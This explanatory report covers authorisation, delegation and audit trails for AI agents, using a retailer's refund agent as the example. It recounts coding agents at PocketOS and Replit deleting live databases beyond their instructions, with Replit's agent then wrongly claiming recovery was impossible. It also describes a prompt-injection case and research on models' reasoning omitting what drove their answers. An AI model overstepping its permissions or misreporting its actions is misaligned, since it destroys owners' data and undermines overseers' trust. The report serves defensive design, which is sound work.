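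The rule works worst for refusals. If the agent wrongly refuses a $48 refund, the retailer keeps the money, so a calculation based on payments shows no loss. But the customer may need the $48 for groceries, and if the agent refuses certain groups of customers more often, that unfairness won't appear in the accounts either. The retailer could add an estimate of complaints and lost business to *L*, but *L* would still include only the retailer's share of the harm. It is simpler to let the agent approve refunds alone and send every proposed refusal to a clerk. If the agent would refuse 2% of requests, a clerk would review 200 a month, which would take ten hours and cost $400.

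Whether an action is reversible also depends on when someone discovers the mistake. Suppose the retailer can cancel a card refund only until midnight. The warehouse discovered the wrong kettle a week after the refund, so in practice the retailer could not reverse a payment made through this kind of error. Similarly, an organisation that keeps backups for 30 days but reviews deletions every quarter may discover a wrongly deleted record after the backup has gone. An action belongs in a reversible tier only if the organisation will normally find errors while it can still undo them. The retailer could open parcels sooner or hold certain refunds until it has opened them, though holding refunds would make honest customers wait longer for their money.

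### Writing the standing approval

Terminal 3, a data-privacy firm in Hong Kong, pays its salaries under one monthly authorisation. Before each payroll run, its human resources director issues the agent a digital authorisation. According to IMDA's case study, this specifies which employee records the agent may use, which contribution rates apply and which expense claims it may accept, and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. The authorisation covers one payroll cycle, so the director has to look at the figures again the following month.

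The retailer's version could fit on a page:

| Part | What the retailer might write |
|---|---|
| Scope | Refunds to the card that paid for the order, if the warehouse scanned the parcel within the return period |
| Limits | $200 per refund; $300 per customer in any 30 days; 40 refunds an hour; $30,000 a day |
| Exceptions | A clerk handles second refunds on the same order and every proposed refusal |
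| Owner | The head of customer operations, by name, and a named deputy |
| Expiry | Six months after signature |
| Suspension | The agent stops paying if it reaches the daily limit, if sample checks find errors in more than 4% of refunds, or if the model changes |

Software will enforce the scope, so a program must be able to test every line of it. A line such as "reasonable refunds for loyal customers" would let the agent decide the limits of its own authority. The daily limit is $30,000, one and a half times the normal $20,000, so a rush of returns after Christmas could reach it. The owner would then have to raise the limit in writing, which is a small nuisance but creates a record of who decided.

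No list of exceptions will be complete. It may not cover, for example, a refund on an order paid partly with a gift card. IMDA recommends that the system block an action by default when no approval policy covers it or when the person who should approve it is unreachable. The customer's request would then wait for a clerk rather than be refused. Even a permitted action may need review if it takes an unusual form. Tencent's CodeBuddy, for instance, can require fresh approval for a command the user has already allowed if a new version of it looks suspicious.

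The owner named in the document needs the power to switch the agent off. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving people authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and roll back actions it has prepared. Names go out of date when people change jobs. Singapore's government technology agency is building an internal register of its agencies' AI agents and the officers responsible for them, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). A retailer with one agent has little need for a register, but it needs a rule that the agent's approval lapses when the owner leaves.

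If a standing approval has an expiry date, someone has to look at the results before renewing it. IMDA advises a review before the expiry date if the model, tools, business or regulations change, or if performance gets worse. It suggests a full review for a new model or greater autonomy and a lighter one for small edits to the agent's instructions. The lighter review may not be enough for an agent that pays out money, since rewording a sentence about the return period could affect every refund that night.

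Renewal is also the natural time to widen the limits. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes moving an agent through stages, from making recommendations to acting independently within set boundaries, as it proves reliable. The paper illustrates the idea with a customer-service email agent but doesn't test it. The retailer could start with a limit of $50 and raise it to $200 after six months of acceptable results.

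The document should also cover what happens when the clerks fall behind. A faulty scanner might send them 900 refunds when they have time to review only 440. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends responding to such a backlog by slowing the system down, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. The retailer should choose one of these in advance, because otherwise the clerks will probably clear the queue by going back to spending eight seconds on each case.

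## Giving the agent an identity and limited authority

The head of customer operations' signature on the one-page refund approval doesn't change the payment system, which will pay any refund requested with a valid key, whether it is for $48 or $4,800. The retailer still has to turn each line of the approval into a check that a program runs before paying a refund, and give the agent a key limited to what the approval permits.

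Each request has to pass authentication, which establishes who is making it, and authorisation, which establishes whether they are allowed to make it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how the two work for agents in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They argue that software outside the model should decide whether to authorise each tool call, because a valid key shows only which program made the request.

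The key is usually a token, a string of characters that the receiving system uses to determine what the holder may do and until when. Many tokens follow OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar app read someone's appointments without their password. OAuth permissions, called scopes, are coarse. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify who may receive the email or for what task. A scope for refunds would leave out the $200 limit and the return scan. Extensions to OAuth can add details of a particular transaction, but no token can keep a running total of what a customer has received this month.

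The retailer would therefore enforce its approval in several places. Most of the enforcement would happen in a gateway, a checking program between the agent and the payment system.

| Line in the standing approval | What enforces it |
|---|---|
| Refunds only | The token's scope |
| $200 per refund, to the original card | The gateway, or the token if the payment system can read such details |
| Parcel scanned within the return period | The gateway, which looks up the scan itself |
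| $300 per customer in 30 days, 40 refunds an hour, $30,000 a day | The gateway, which keeps the totals |
| Second refunds and refusals go to a clerk | The gateway |
| Expiry after six months, and suspension | The server that issues tokens, which stops issuing them |

Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put such checks. A check close to the model has more information about the task, but the agent may be able to reach the payment system by another route. A check inside the payment system is hard to avoid but can often identify only the key's holder. The gateway is a reasonable compromise if it alone holds the payment key, and an agent that ignores its instructions then has no key to misuse. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a secure vault keeps the credentials and the agent receives only a reference to them.

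### Whose name goes on the refund

The retailer can let its agent borrow an employee's login, use an account that several programs share, or act under its own identity with a permission someone has delegated to it for a limited time. The customer with the kettle gets $48 whichever option the retailer chooses, but the log differs.

| | Employee's login | Shared service account | Own identity with delegated permission |
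|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry at 3:12 a.m. | The clerk's name | "refund-service" | "refund-agent-01", acting under the standing approval of the head of customer operations |
| What it proves | Someone or something used the clerk's access | One of several company programs paid | This agent paid under a permission from a named person |
| What the agent can do | Everything the clerk can | Everything any of those programs needs | What the permission allows |
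| Effect of shutting off access | Locks out the clerk | Stops the other programs too | Stops only the agent |

Using the employee's login produces the worst record, because it names the employee, who was asleep when the agent acted. It can also lead the other system to treat the agent as a person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full file, including a video that the agent cannot process. The agent suggests a diagnosis from the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had identified the user as a text-only agent, it could have asked a person to review the video.

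The agent's own identity shows that refund-agent-01 made the payment, but not who allowed it to. South and colleagues therefore propose authenticated delegation, which lets the receiving system verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the action. The agent's credential contains its identity, its permissions and their limits, information about the person, and a cryptographic signature that ties the permissions to that person's digital identity.

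For the retailer, such a signature would prove that the permission came from someone with the signing key of the head of customer operations. It wouldn't prove that the head had read the permission or had the right to grant it. IMDA's rule of thumb on the second point is that people should not give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If the head may personally pay out only $10,000 a day, a permission for $30,000 needs a more senior person's signature.

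IMDA also recommends that each agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, and that the organisation issue and track these identities centrally. Each identity should be linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If it is linked to another agent, the retailer would have to follow the links to someone who can answer for the payment. The record should also state whether the agent was acting independently or on behalf of a particular user.

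Many organisations do not yet do this. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In the survey, 43% of organisations ran agents under shared accounts, 31% under a human user's identity and 52% under the identity of an application or running program, while 36% gave agents dedicated identities. The answers overlap because one organisation may use several methods. Only 32% could very clearly tell agents' actions from people's. Aembit, which sponsored the survey, sells identity management for agents.

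### Handing authority down

A larger agent may split its work among sub-agents, which are agents it starts for particular subtasks. Authority then passes from the person to the organisation's systems, to the main agent, to a sub-agent and finally to a tool. Surapani and colleagues found broad agreement among a small number of early proposals that the permission should become narrower at each handover. The refund for the kettle might work like this:

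| Whose authority | Who receives it | What it permits | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Head of customer operations | Approving refunds of up to $30,000 a day | While in the job |
| Head of customer operations | Refund agent | Refunds within the standing approval | Six months, through tokens that last 15 minutes |
| Refund agent | Checking sub-agent | Reading this order, its return scan and the customer's message | Five minutes |
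| Refund agent | Payment sub-agent | One refund of $48 on this order, to the original card | Two minutes, one use |

The refund agent requests a new, narrower permission from the server for each sub-agent instead of passing on its own token, because IMDA recommends that authorisations be non-transferable. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, would require the receiving system to check the whole chain of permissions and reject any step that grants more than the one before it. It also recommends time limits and lets an organisation cap the number of handovers.

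Sub-agents with narrow permissions can still exceed the agent's limits together. If the agent starts five payment sub-agents and each gets its own copy of the limits in the standing approval, together they could make 200 refunds an hour instead of 40, and pay out $150,000 a day instead of $30,000. The gateway has to count every sub-agent's payments toward the one set of limits in the head's approval.

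Withdrawing a delegation may not stop the agent immediately. If the head cancels the approval at noon, the server stops issuing tokens, but a payment system that checks only the expiry time will accept existing tokens until they expire. With 15-minute tokens, an agent making 40 refunds an hour could make about ten more, worth at most $2,000. With tokens that last a day, it could continue until it reached the $30,000 limit. The gateway can prevent this by checking the approval's status before every payment.

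Surapani and colleagues would also suspend an agent's authority after a leaked credential, an unusual pattern of calls, or a change to its model or instructions. A new tool needs the same attention, because an agent that could only read calendars becomes more powerful when engineers let it send email, even if its own code stays the same. Surapani and colleagues advise keeping the identity record after an agent retires, because an investigator may need it later. In Baron's survey, 29% of respondents were very confident that they could quickly cut off a misbehaving agent, while a third didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed.

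The payroll authorisation in IMDA's Terminal 3 case study is a delegation of this kind. It covers a single pay cycle, so it expires even if no one cancels it. Its ceiling, base salaries plus a margin, limits the total the agent can pay but doesn't stop it from paying the wrong person. If salaries came to $500,000 and the margin were 5%, the agent could transfer up to $525,000, so it could send one employee's $6,000 to a stranger's account without exceeding the ceiling. To prevent that, the permission would also have to fix the bank details, and someone other than the agent would have to control changes to them.

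Few organisations can buy such a chain complete. *AI Identity* reports that no widely deployed token format carries a delegation chain that others can verify cryptographically. OAuth is designed for cases where a person is present to consent and authority passes once, from one program to another. A refund made at 3:12 a.m. through two sub-agents meets neither condition. For now, the retailer would have to link the steps itself, for example by attaching the number of the standing approval to every token and call.

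### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate access for their own purposes. The term is older than AI agents, but agents are unusually vulnerable because they read text from strangers and have access to important systems. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, a technique known as prompt injection.

Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email requests a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user had authorised it only to read. The finance sub-agent holds a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment system can confirm who called it, but it cannot detect that the request came from an email rather than from the user.

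Developers can reduce the risk by training models to ignore such text or by filtering it out beforehand, but an attacker can try again. If a filter stops 98% of malicious messages and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 100 has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. Surapani and colleagues conclude that designers should assume some attacks will succeed and limit what a deceived agent can do.

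In the kettle example, the checking sub-agent reads the customer's message but can't pay, and the payment sub-agent doesn't see the message. A customer might still persuade the main agent to request a refund on somebody else's order, but the money would go to the card that paid for that order, so the customer would gain nothing. If a customer falsely claimed to have returned a parcel, the gateway would reject the refund because it relies on the warehouse's scan instead of the agent's summary.

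The paper recommends that after reading untrusted text, an agent should lose its right to make changes until it obtains fresh authorisation. This is hard to apply literally at a refund desk, because every refund begins with a customer's message and a clerk would have to reauthorise all 10,000. A program can reauthorise them instead if it uses only records that customers and the agent can't alter. It will also block refunds to some honest customers, such as one whose parcel the warehouse failed to scan, and those cases would go to a clerk.

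### Calls that lead back to nobody

Surapani and colleagues use the term "authenticated-but-unattributed" for a call that passes every technical check but can't be connected with anything a person authorised. Suppose a refund agent and an engineer's test script both use the account "refund-service", and the log shows that this account paid $48 at 3:12 a.m. The payment system recognised the account, but nobody can establish which program paid or under what approval. Surapani and colleagues consider such a call more dangerous than one with no valid credential because it looks legitimate.

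This failure differs from the confused deputy. If a forged email tricks the agent into paying, a good log may correctly connect the payment to the head's standing approval, even though the head would never have wanted it.

Surapani and colleagues cite a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Strata Identity's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026) describes the result the same way, but the press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which ran the survey, says "a human or system". If the press release is accurate, at most 28% could trace actions to a person in all their environments. Strata, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The 285 respondents were IT and security professionals surveyed in September and October 2025, so the figure is more than a year old.

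Baron's survey was more positive, with 69% agreeing that they could trace an agent's action to its "context or initiator", though only 25% agreed strongly. Its question was less strict, because context needn't include a person and respondents didn't have to vouch for every environment. Neither survey tested whether respondents could actually trace an action. The retailer could test this by choosing 20 refunds at random and asking someone to name the agent, the approval and the person behind each.

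### Separation of duties

Accountants have long insisted that no single employee should control a payment from start to finish. One person adds suppliers to the system, another approves their invoices and a third releases the money. An employee who wants to steal then needs accomplices, and several people have a chance to catch an honest mistake.

PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to all three steps can undo this arrangement. Even an agent that invents nothing can mistake a forged invoice for evidence that a supplier exists, then create the supplier, approve the invoice and send the money, all with valid permissions.

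Three agents with separate keys are safer, because a thief who steals one key can't complete the payment. But the agents may still make the same mistakes if they run on the same model. Suppose each agent misses 10% of forged invoices. One forgery in 1,000 gets past all three if their errors are independent, but one in ten does if they all miss the same forgeries. At least one step should therefore depend on something other than that model, such as a fixed rule, a record from another source or a person.

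The same problem can arise with the return records, even though the retailer's agent doesn't buy anything. The gateway pays only if the warehouse has scanned the parcel. If the agent could edit that scan, perhaps to correct errors, it could create the evidence for its own payments. It should have read-only access to the scan and mark orders as returned in a separate field. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the refund limits, customers' card details or its own permissions.

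### How one token deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. A coding agent deleted the company's live database on Friday, 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry. PocketOS's founder published the most detailed account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

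The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed a token to do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes. This volume held the live database. A single request, with no confirmation step, deleted the volume and the backups stored with it. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the weekend helping rental firms rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

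Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token had full power and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that this token covered the whole account, but that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

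Both can be partly right. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists limit where the holder can act, but PocketOS also needed to restrict which actions the agent could take there. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented the deletion. But if PocketOS needed to manage domains for its live service, even a project token might have let the agent delete the live data. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that connect through OAuth.

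Accounts of the recovery also conflict. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) describes the first repair, in which PocketOS recovered from the three-month-old backup and still had gaps. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab says the customer got all its data back. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reports that Railway recovered a newer backup, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

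*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) dates the recovery to Sunday, while *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that Crane confirmed it on Monday. Crane's post may have appeared late on Sunday in America, when it was already Monday in Europe. Crane and the chief executive of Railway agree that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in direct contact. The wait before that lasted more than 30 hours, partly because, as Railway told Chandler, a support engineer thought someone was already handling the case.

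The agent requested the deletion despite instructions against destructive commands. Railway's system treated the request like any other with a valid token, such as one from an automated script. It could connect the deletion to PocketOS's account but not to a task that anyone at PocketOS had authorised.

Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions requested this way, as its website already did. With that delay, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion despite the token's excessive permissions. Crane acknowledged to critics that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer". The retailer could make the same mistake even if its refund agent receives only 15-minute tokens. If an old payment key sits in a file that the agent can read, the agent can pay refunds without going through the gateway.

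## What the audit trail has to record

An audit trail is the time-ordered record of what the agent proposed, what the checks permitted and what the agent did. It needs to include the identity and the rule behind each step, and the information the agent relied on. A payment log doesn't include all of this. If a program bypasses the gateway and pays a refund with an old key, the payment system will still log the payment, but the gateway will have no matching entry. Someone who compares the two logs can find the refund, but they can't tell from the payment log which program paid it, what information it relied on or which approval was supposed to cover it.

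### Five questions about an action

Nian and colleagues derive what to record from the conclusion an auditor has to reach. A defensible conclusion must identify the action and its context, determine whether the action complied with a stated policy, assign responsibility and establish how trustworthy the evidence is. Each of these requirements gives one condition for the audit trail.

| Condition | Question | How the kettle refund could fail it |
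|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists a refund but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that the gateway blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Nobody stored the return date |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the payment sub-agent but not the agent that started it |
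| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the evidence? | An engineer could have changed the log unnoticed |

Each condition can fail while the other four hold, although the first four are worth little if someone could have altered the record.

The list is a useful checklist but not a proven standard. Nian and colleagues do not formally prove that the five conditions are enough, give no guidance on how complete a record must be, and have not yet audited a live system against all five. The conditions also cover only compliance. The kettle refund complied with every rule, even though the parcel contained the wrong kettle. The retailer therefore also needs a link from each payment to what later came of it.

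### How a complete list of tool calls can mislead

A log can list every action and still be of little use, for example if it records each database call but leaves out the query and the data returned. Nian and colleagues measure missing actions and missing details separately. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields recorded for those actions. If the retailer logs all 10,000 refunds but keeps only four of the ten necessary fields for each, the log's coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 40%.

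A log can give full details of every completed call and still omit the blocked attempts and approvals that came before it. In the paper's example of an office agent that emails confidential material, the log might show only that the agent read customer records and then sent the email. Suppose a policy check had blocked the agent's first attempt, and a person had approved a reworded version. An auditor who can't see those steps can't tell whether the email was routine or the agent had reworded it to get past the check.

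The refund agent could do something similar. A customer asks for $240, and the gateway holds the refund for a clerk to review. The agent then proposes $200, which is within the limit, so the gateway lets it through. A list of payments would show only the $200 refund. An auditor needs a record of the held proposal to see that the agent avoided the clerk's review. The explanation may be innocent, such as a $40 discount that the agent overlooked the first time. To find out, the auditor also needs to see what the agent read between the two proposals.

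Handovers between agents also make it hard to find the source of an error. If a payment sub-agent sends the wrong amount, the checking sub-agent may have misread the order, or the main agent may have passed on the wrong figure. Engineers who can see only the last call may repair the wrong component.

A missing approval entry is also ambiguous, because either nobody approved the refund or nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking when each phase of a task begins and ends, though they consider the problem unsolved. The retailer's gateway can at least record "no approval needed, amount below limit" for the kettle refund.

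### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the retailer requires someone other than the requester to approve refunds over $200. To check whether a refund complied, an auditor needs to know the amount, who requested the refund, who approved it and when, and when the system paid it.

A customer phones about a $340 coffee machine, and clerk 17 asks the agent to refund it. The log shows the request from clerk 17 at 2:01 p.m., an approval at 2:05 and the payment at 2:06, but not who gave the approval. The retailer followed its rule if clerk 22 approved the refund, but not if clerk 17 did. The log would be the same in either case, so it cannot show which clerk approved the refund.

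Nian and colleagues prove the general result. Let *F* be the set of fields needed to decide a rule, and let *R* be the set of fields that the record holds about the relevant steps, across all its entries. The record can settle the rule only if

*F* ⊆ *R*,

which means that every field in *F* is also in *R*. If even one is missing, the rule is undecidable, a third possible result besides "comply" and "violate". The retailer could add ten million entries about the coffee machine without settling the question, unless one of them identified the approver.

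The paper says this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from calling a field "needed". It is also slightly too strict here, because some refunds can be judged without knowing who approved them. A $48 refund complies whoever approved it, because the rule covers only refunds over $200. A $340 refund paid before anyone approved it breaks the rule, whoever approved it later. But if a large refund was approved before payment, nobody can tell whether it complied without knowing who approved it, and those are the refunds the retailer wrote the rule for. If there were 400 a month, the retailer would have 4,800 more each year that nobody could ever clear.

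Nian and colleagues propose measuring the share of rules that can be decided from the record, but an overall score can hide such a gap. A retailer with 20 rules would score 95% if only this rule were undecidable, even though it protects the largest payments.

The retailer can look for such gaps before launch by going through the standing approval line by line and listing the fields that each check needs. The $300 cap per customer, for instance, applies to all the customer's refunds in the past 30 days, including any that clerks paid by hand, so the agent's own log isn't enough to confirm that a refund stays within the cap. The fields can be in different systems as long as the entries share a number for matching them.

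It is easy to forget to record which version of the policy applied to each decision. If the retailer started the agent with a $50 refund limit and later raised it to $200, a reviewer can't tell whether a $120 refund complied without knowing which limit applied at the time.

The result applies only to rules that a program can check from recorded facts. No field in the record can show whether the agent treated a customer considerately. Nian and colleagues leave open how far a record could show whether an agent followed rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

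### One complete refund record

For the kettle, the full record might look like this. The last column shows how much of it a typical payment log would contain.

| Part | Entry | In a typical payment log? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Refund R-4817 on order 20931, with the customer's message as received at 3:11 a.m. | The order number |
| Evidence consulted | Price paid, $48; parcel scanned on day 12 of a 30-day return period; the time the agent read each record | No |
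| Policy version | Refund policy 7 | No |
| Model and configuration | Exact model version, instructions version 12, tool list version 5, settings | No |
| Rule result | Allowed: $48 of $200 for one refund; $48 of $300 for this customer; 14 of 40 refunds this hour; $2,690 of $30,000 today | No |
| Authority used | refund-agent-01, under standing approval 3 from the head of customer operations, through a payment sub-agent with a one-use token | The account name |
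| Tool call | Refund $48.00 on order 20931 to the original card, reference R-4817, 3:12:06 a.m. | Most of it |
| System response | Accepted, payment reference P-90352, 3:12:07 a.m. | Yes |
| Later outcome | Entries from the bank and the warehouse that carry the number R-4817 | Perhaps the bank's |

For a refund that a clerk approves, the retailer would also record the clerk's identity, the time, the decision and what the clerk's screen displayed. A blocked proposal needs the same record, except for the payment.

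The record should store a copy of the evidence as the agent saw it, because the data in other systems can change. If the record only links to a warehouse scan and a worker later corrects the scan date, the change could make a proper refund look wrong or an improper one look right. The record should also include the customer's original message, because if it contained hidden instructions, that text may be the only sign of them.

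Recording the model and configuration lets the retailer find every refund that a faulty change affected. If version 12 of the instructions contained a mistake and ran for three days, the retailer would need to recheck about 1,000 refunds. Without the version number, it might have to recheck all 10,000 from that month. The retailer also has to keep the original output, because the same model may take different steps if it runs the case again.

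The rule result includes the numbers behind it because an auditor may need to check the gateway too. If the record shows the customer's running total as well as "allowed", the auditor can add up the earlier refunds and see whether the gateway counted correctly.

### What MCP and tracing standards leave out

The refund call may reach the payment software through MCP. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project named audit trails among the problems companies run into when they deploy MCP. The next version came out in July, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the protocol's own logging feature as deprecated, meaning that it still works but new software shouldn't adopt it. For structured records, the project points developers to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. A Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap published after the July release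 makes agent identity and delegation a priority but doesn't mention audit trails.

Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, argued in September 2026 that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has improved control over access but lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. This is a little harsh on tracing, because MCP's July version standardizes the names of the identifiers that connect the steps of one task across several programs. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, a trace can now follow a tool call from the user's application through the MCP server to whatever that server calls, and a compatible tool can display it as a single tree. But in the example from the Model Context Protocol proposal, the tracing addition to a call is just one string of identifiers, which connects whatever log entries programs write without specifying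 what those entries must contain.

Other changes in the July version leave more of the matching to the retailer. Suppose the payment system pays $48, but the connection breaks before its reply arrives. The agent's software must send the call again as a new request with a new request ID. The two requests then look separate in the MCP traffic, and the payment system may pay twice. The retailer can link the requests by putting its own refund number, R-4817, in the call, and can prevent a double payment by having the payment system refuse to pay the same refund number again. The new version also removes session IDs, which had linked a series of calls, so the retailer has to use the refund number for that too.

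Approvals need to be recorded with similar care. An MCP server can ask the user a question during a call, and the July version allows this only while the server is working on a request, so each question has a known origin. But it drops the identifier that some of these questions used to carry, so a server that needs to match answers to questions must add its own. In the Model Context Protocol announcement's example, the server asks whether to delete three files and the user answers yes or no. Unless the retailer adds the clerk's identity to such an answer, no one could tell from it whether the coffee-machine rule was followed.

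OpenTelemetry covers more of the record. It calls the record of a task a trace and each step in it a span. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines standard fields for the agent's ID and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered. Recording both models is useful because the request may not specify a version. In the examples, the requested model is "gpt-4" and the one that answers is "gpt-4-0613", which is a particular version.

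By default, these spans leave out the messages, the agent's instructions and the definitions of its tools, so developers have to switch each one on. The conventions have no standard field for the person who approved an action, the policy version or the later outcome. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page lists fields for MCP calls, including the method and the protocol version, but these don't record any of those three things either. The retailer can add its own fields, but a supplier's software won't necessarily fill them in or use the same names.

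The conventions, which moved to a separate repository in June, also had no official release as of 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). A company that builds on them now should expect some field names to change and should store the version of the conventions with its records.

Traces may also be incomplete as an audit trail. Engineers mainly use them to find slow or failing software, for which a sample is often enough, and OpenTelemetry specifies which fields should be available early to help decide what to sample. If the retailer kept 10% of its traces, it would have records of about 1,000 of the month's 10,000 refunds, probably not including the kettle refund. The retailer should either turn off sampling for every call that moves money or write its audit record separately.

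### The agent's own explanation

Asking the agent is the easiest way to fill a gap in the record after something goes wrong, but it is risky, as an incident with Replit's coding agent showed in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using the agent to build an app and had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

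Lemkin asked the agent what had happened and published its replies. The agent wrote that it had acted without permission, that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, and that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

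The agent correctly reported the deletion, which anyone could confirm by looking at the database. Its claim about the rollback was wrong, and the data might have stayed lost if Lemkin had believed it. Nobody could check its claim that it had panicked. After a serious mistake, people often say they panicked, and a model trained on human writing can produce the same sentence whatever led to its action.

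A model asked to explain an earlier action generates new text from the conversation and any other material it has been given. It has no separate store of reasons. If the material includes an accurate log, the model may summarise it well, but the log is still the evidence. If the log is incomplete, the model may fill the gap with something plausible. The wording of the question may also affect the answer, so "Why did you ignore the policy?" may produce an apology even if the agent followed the policy.

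Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because a later complaint can't have influenced it, but it may still omit what drove the action. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to questions and looking at cases in which a model changed its answer to follow the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

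Later evidence gives more support for reading a model's reasoning, though it doesn't show that the reasoning is complete. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) compared monitors that could read a model's reasoning with monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. Access to the reasoning made monitoring considerably more effective, and longer reasoning generally helped. The two papers' findings are compatible, because reasoning that often leaves out an influence can still reveal many problems that can't be seen from the actions alone. Both papers tested models that are now more than a year old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

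The retailer should therefore keep the agent's reasoning where it can, label it as the agent's statement, and use it to decide what to investigate, but never to fill in the other fields. If the agent writes that the warehouse scanned the parcel on time, the record must still include the gateway's own copy of the scan. Dayos stores its ticketing agent's reasons and confidence scores and can use them to find patterns in the agent's mistakes, but an auditor would still have to check whether each fix worked.

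### The cost of keeping the record

Storage is the smallest cost for a business like the retailer. If each refund produced 500 kilobytes of text and images, 10,000 refunds a month would take up 5 gigabytes, or 60 gigabytes over a year. At two to three cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a full year's records would cost less than $2 a month. Specialised monitoring services charge more, and a coding agent that works for hours produces far longer records. The retailer can save space by storing repeated material once, such as version 12 of the instructions, and referring to it by number in each refund's record. OpenTelemetry advises against including tool definitions by default because they can be large, but the retailer could keep them available in the same way.

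A detailed audit trail collects personal data in one place, where a thief or a curious employee could find it. Customers may describe an illness or give a home address when they explain a return, and OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain sensitive information. Nian and colleagues accept that full records can conflict with laws that require companies to collect as little personal data as possible. They suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but don't establish which of these keeps a record complete enough for an audit.

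Careless redaction can make a rule undecidable again. If the retailer deletes clerks' names to protect its staff, nobody can check whether someone other than the requester approved the coffee machine. But the check only needs to establish that the requester and the approver were different people, so the retailer can replace each name with a fixed code and store the list that matches codes to names elsewhere. A program can then compare the codes, and only an authorised investigator can look up the names. This fails if one clerk has two codes, so the retailer must assign one code to each person, not to each login.

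The retailer can treat other fields in the same way. The gateway needs a reference to the original card but not the full card number. The retailer can move the customer's message to a separate store, which fewer people can open and where messages are deleted sooner, and keep the refund number in the main record. How long the retailer must keep each part depends partly on the law.

Trade secrets can also end up in the record. Someone who obtained the retailer's rule results would learn how much they could claim without a clerk looking at the case. An outside auditor may need to see those limits, but a customer who disputes one refund needs only the facts of that case and the rule that applied to it.

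A company that sells a ready-made refund agent may refuse to disclose the agent's instructions, and some model providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning. The retailer should find out about such limits before it buys. It could accept version numbers in place of the instructions if the contract required the supplier to keep every version and show it to an independent auditor after an incident. Nian and colleagues propose a short "Auditability Card" on which a supplier states which actions and phases its system records, which rules a program can check, how far back it can trace responsibility, what protects the record and what happens if logs go missing. According to the responsibility entry on their own sample card, Aegis traces the chain of delegation only in part.

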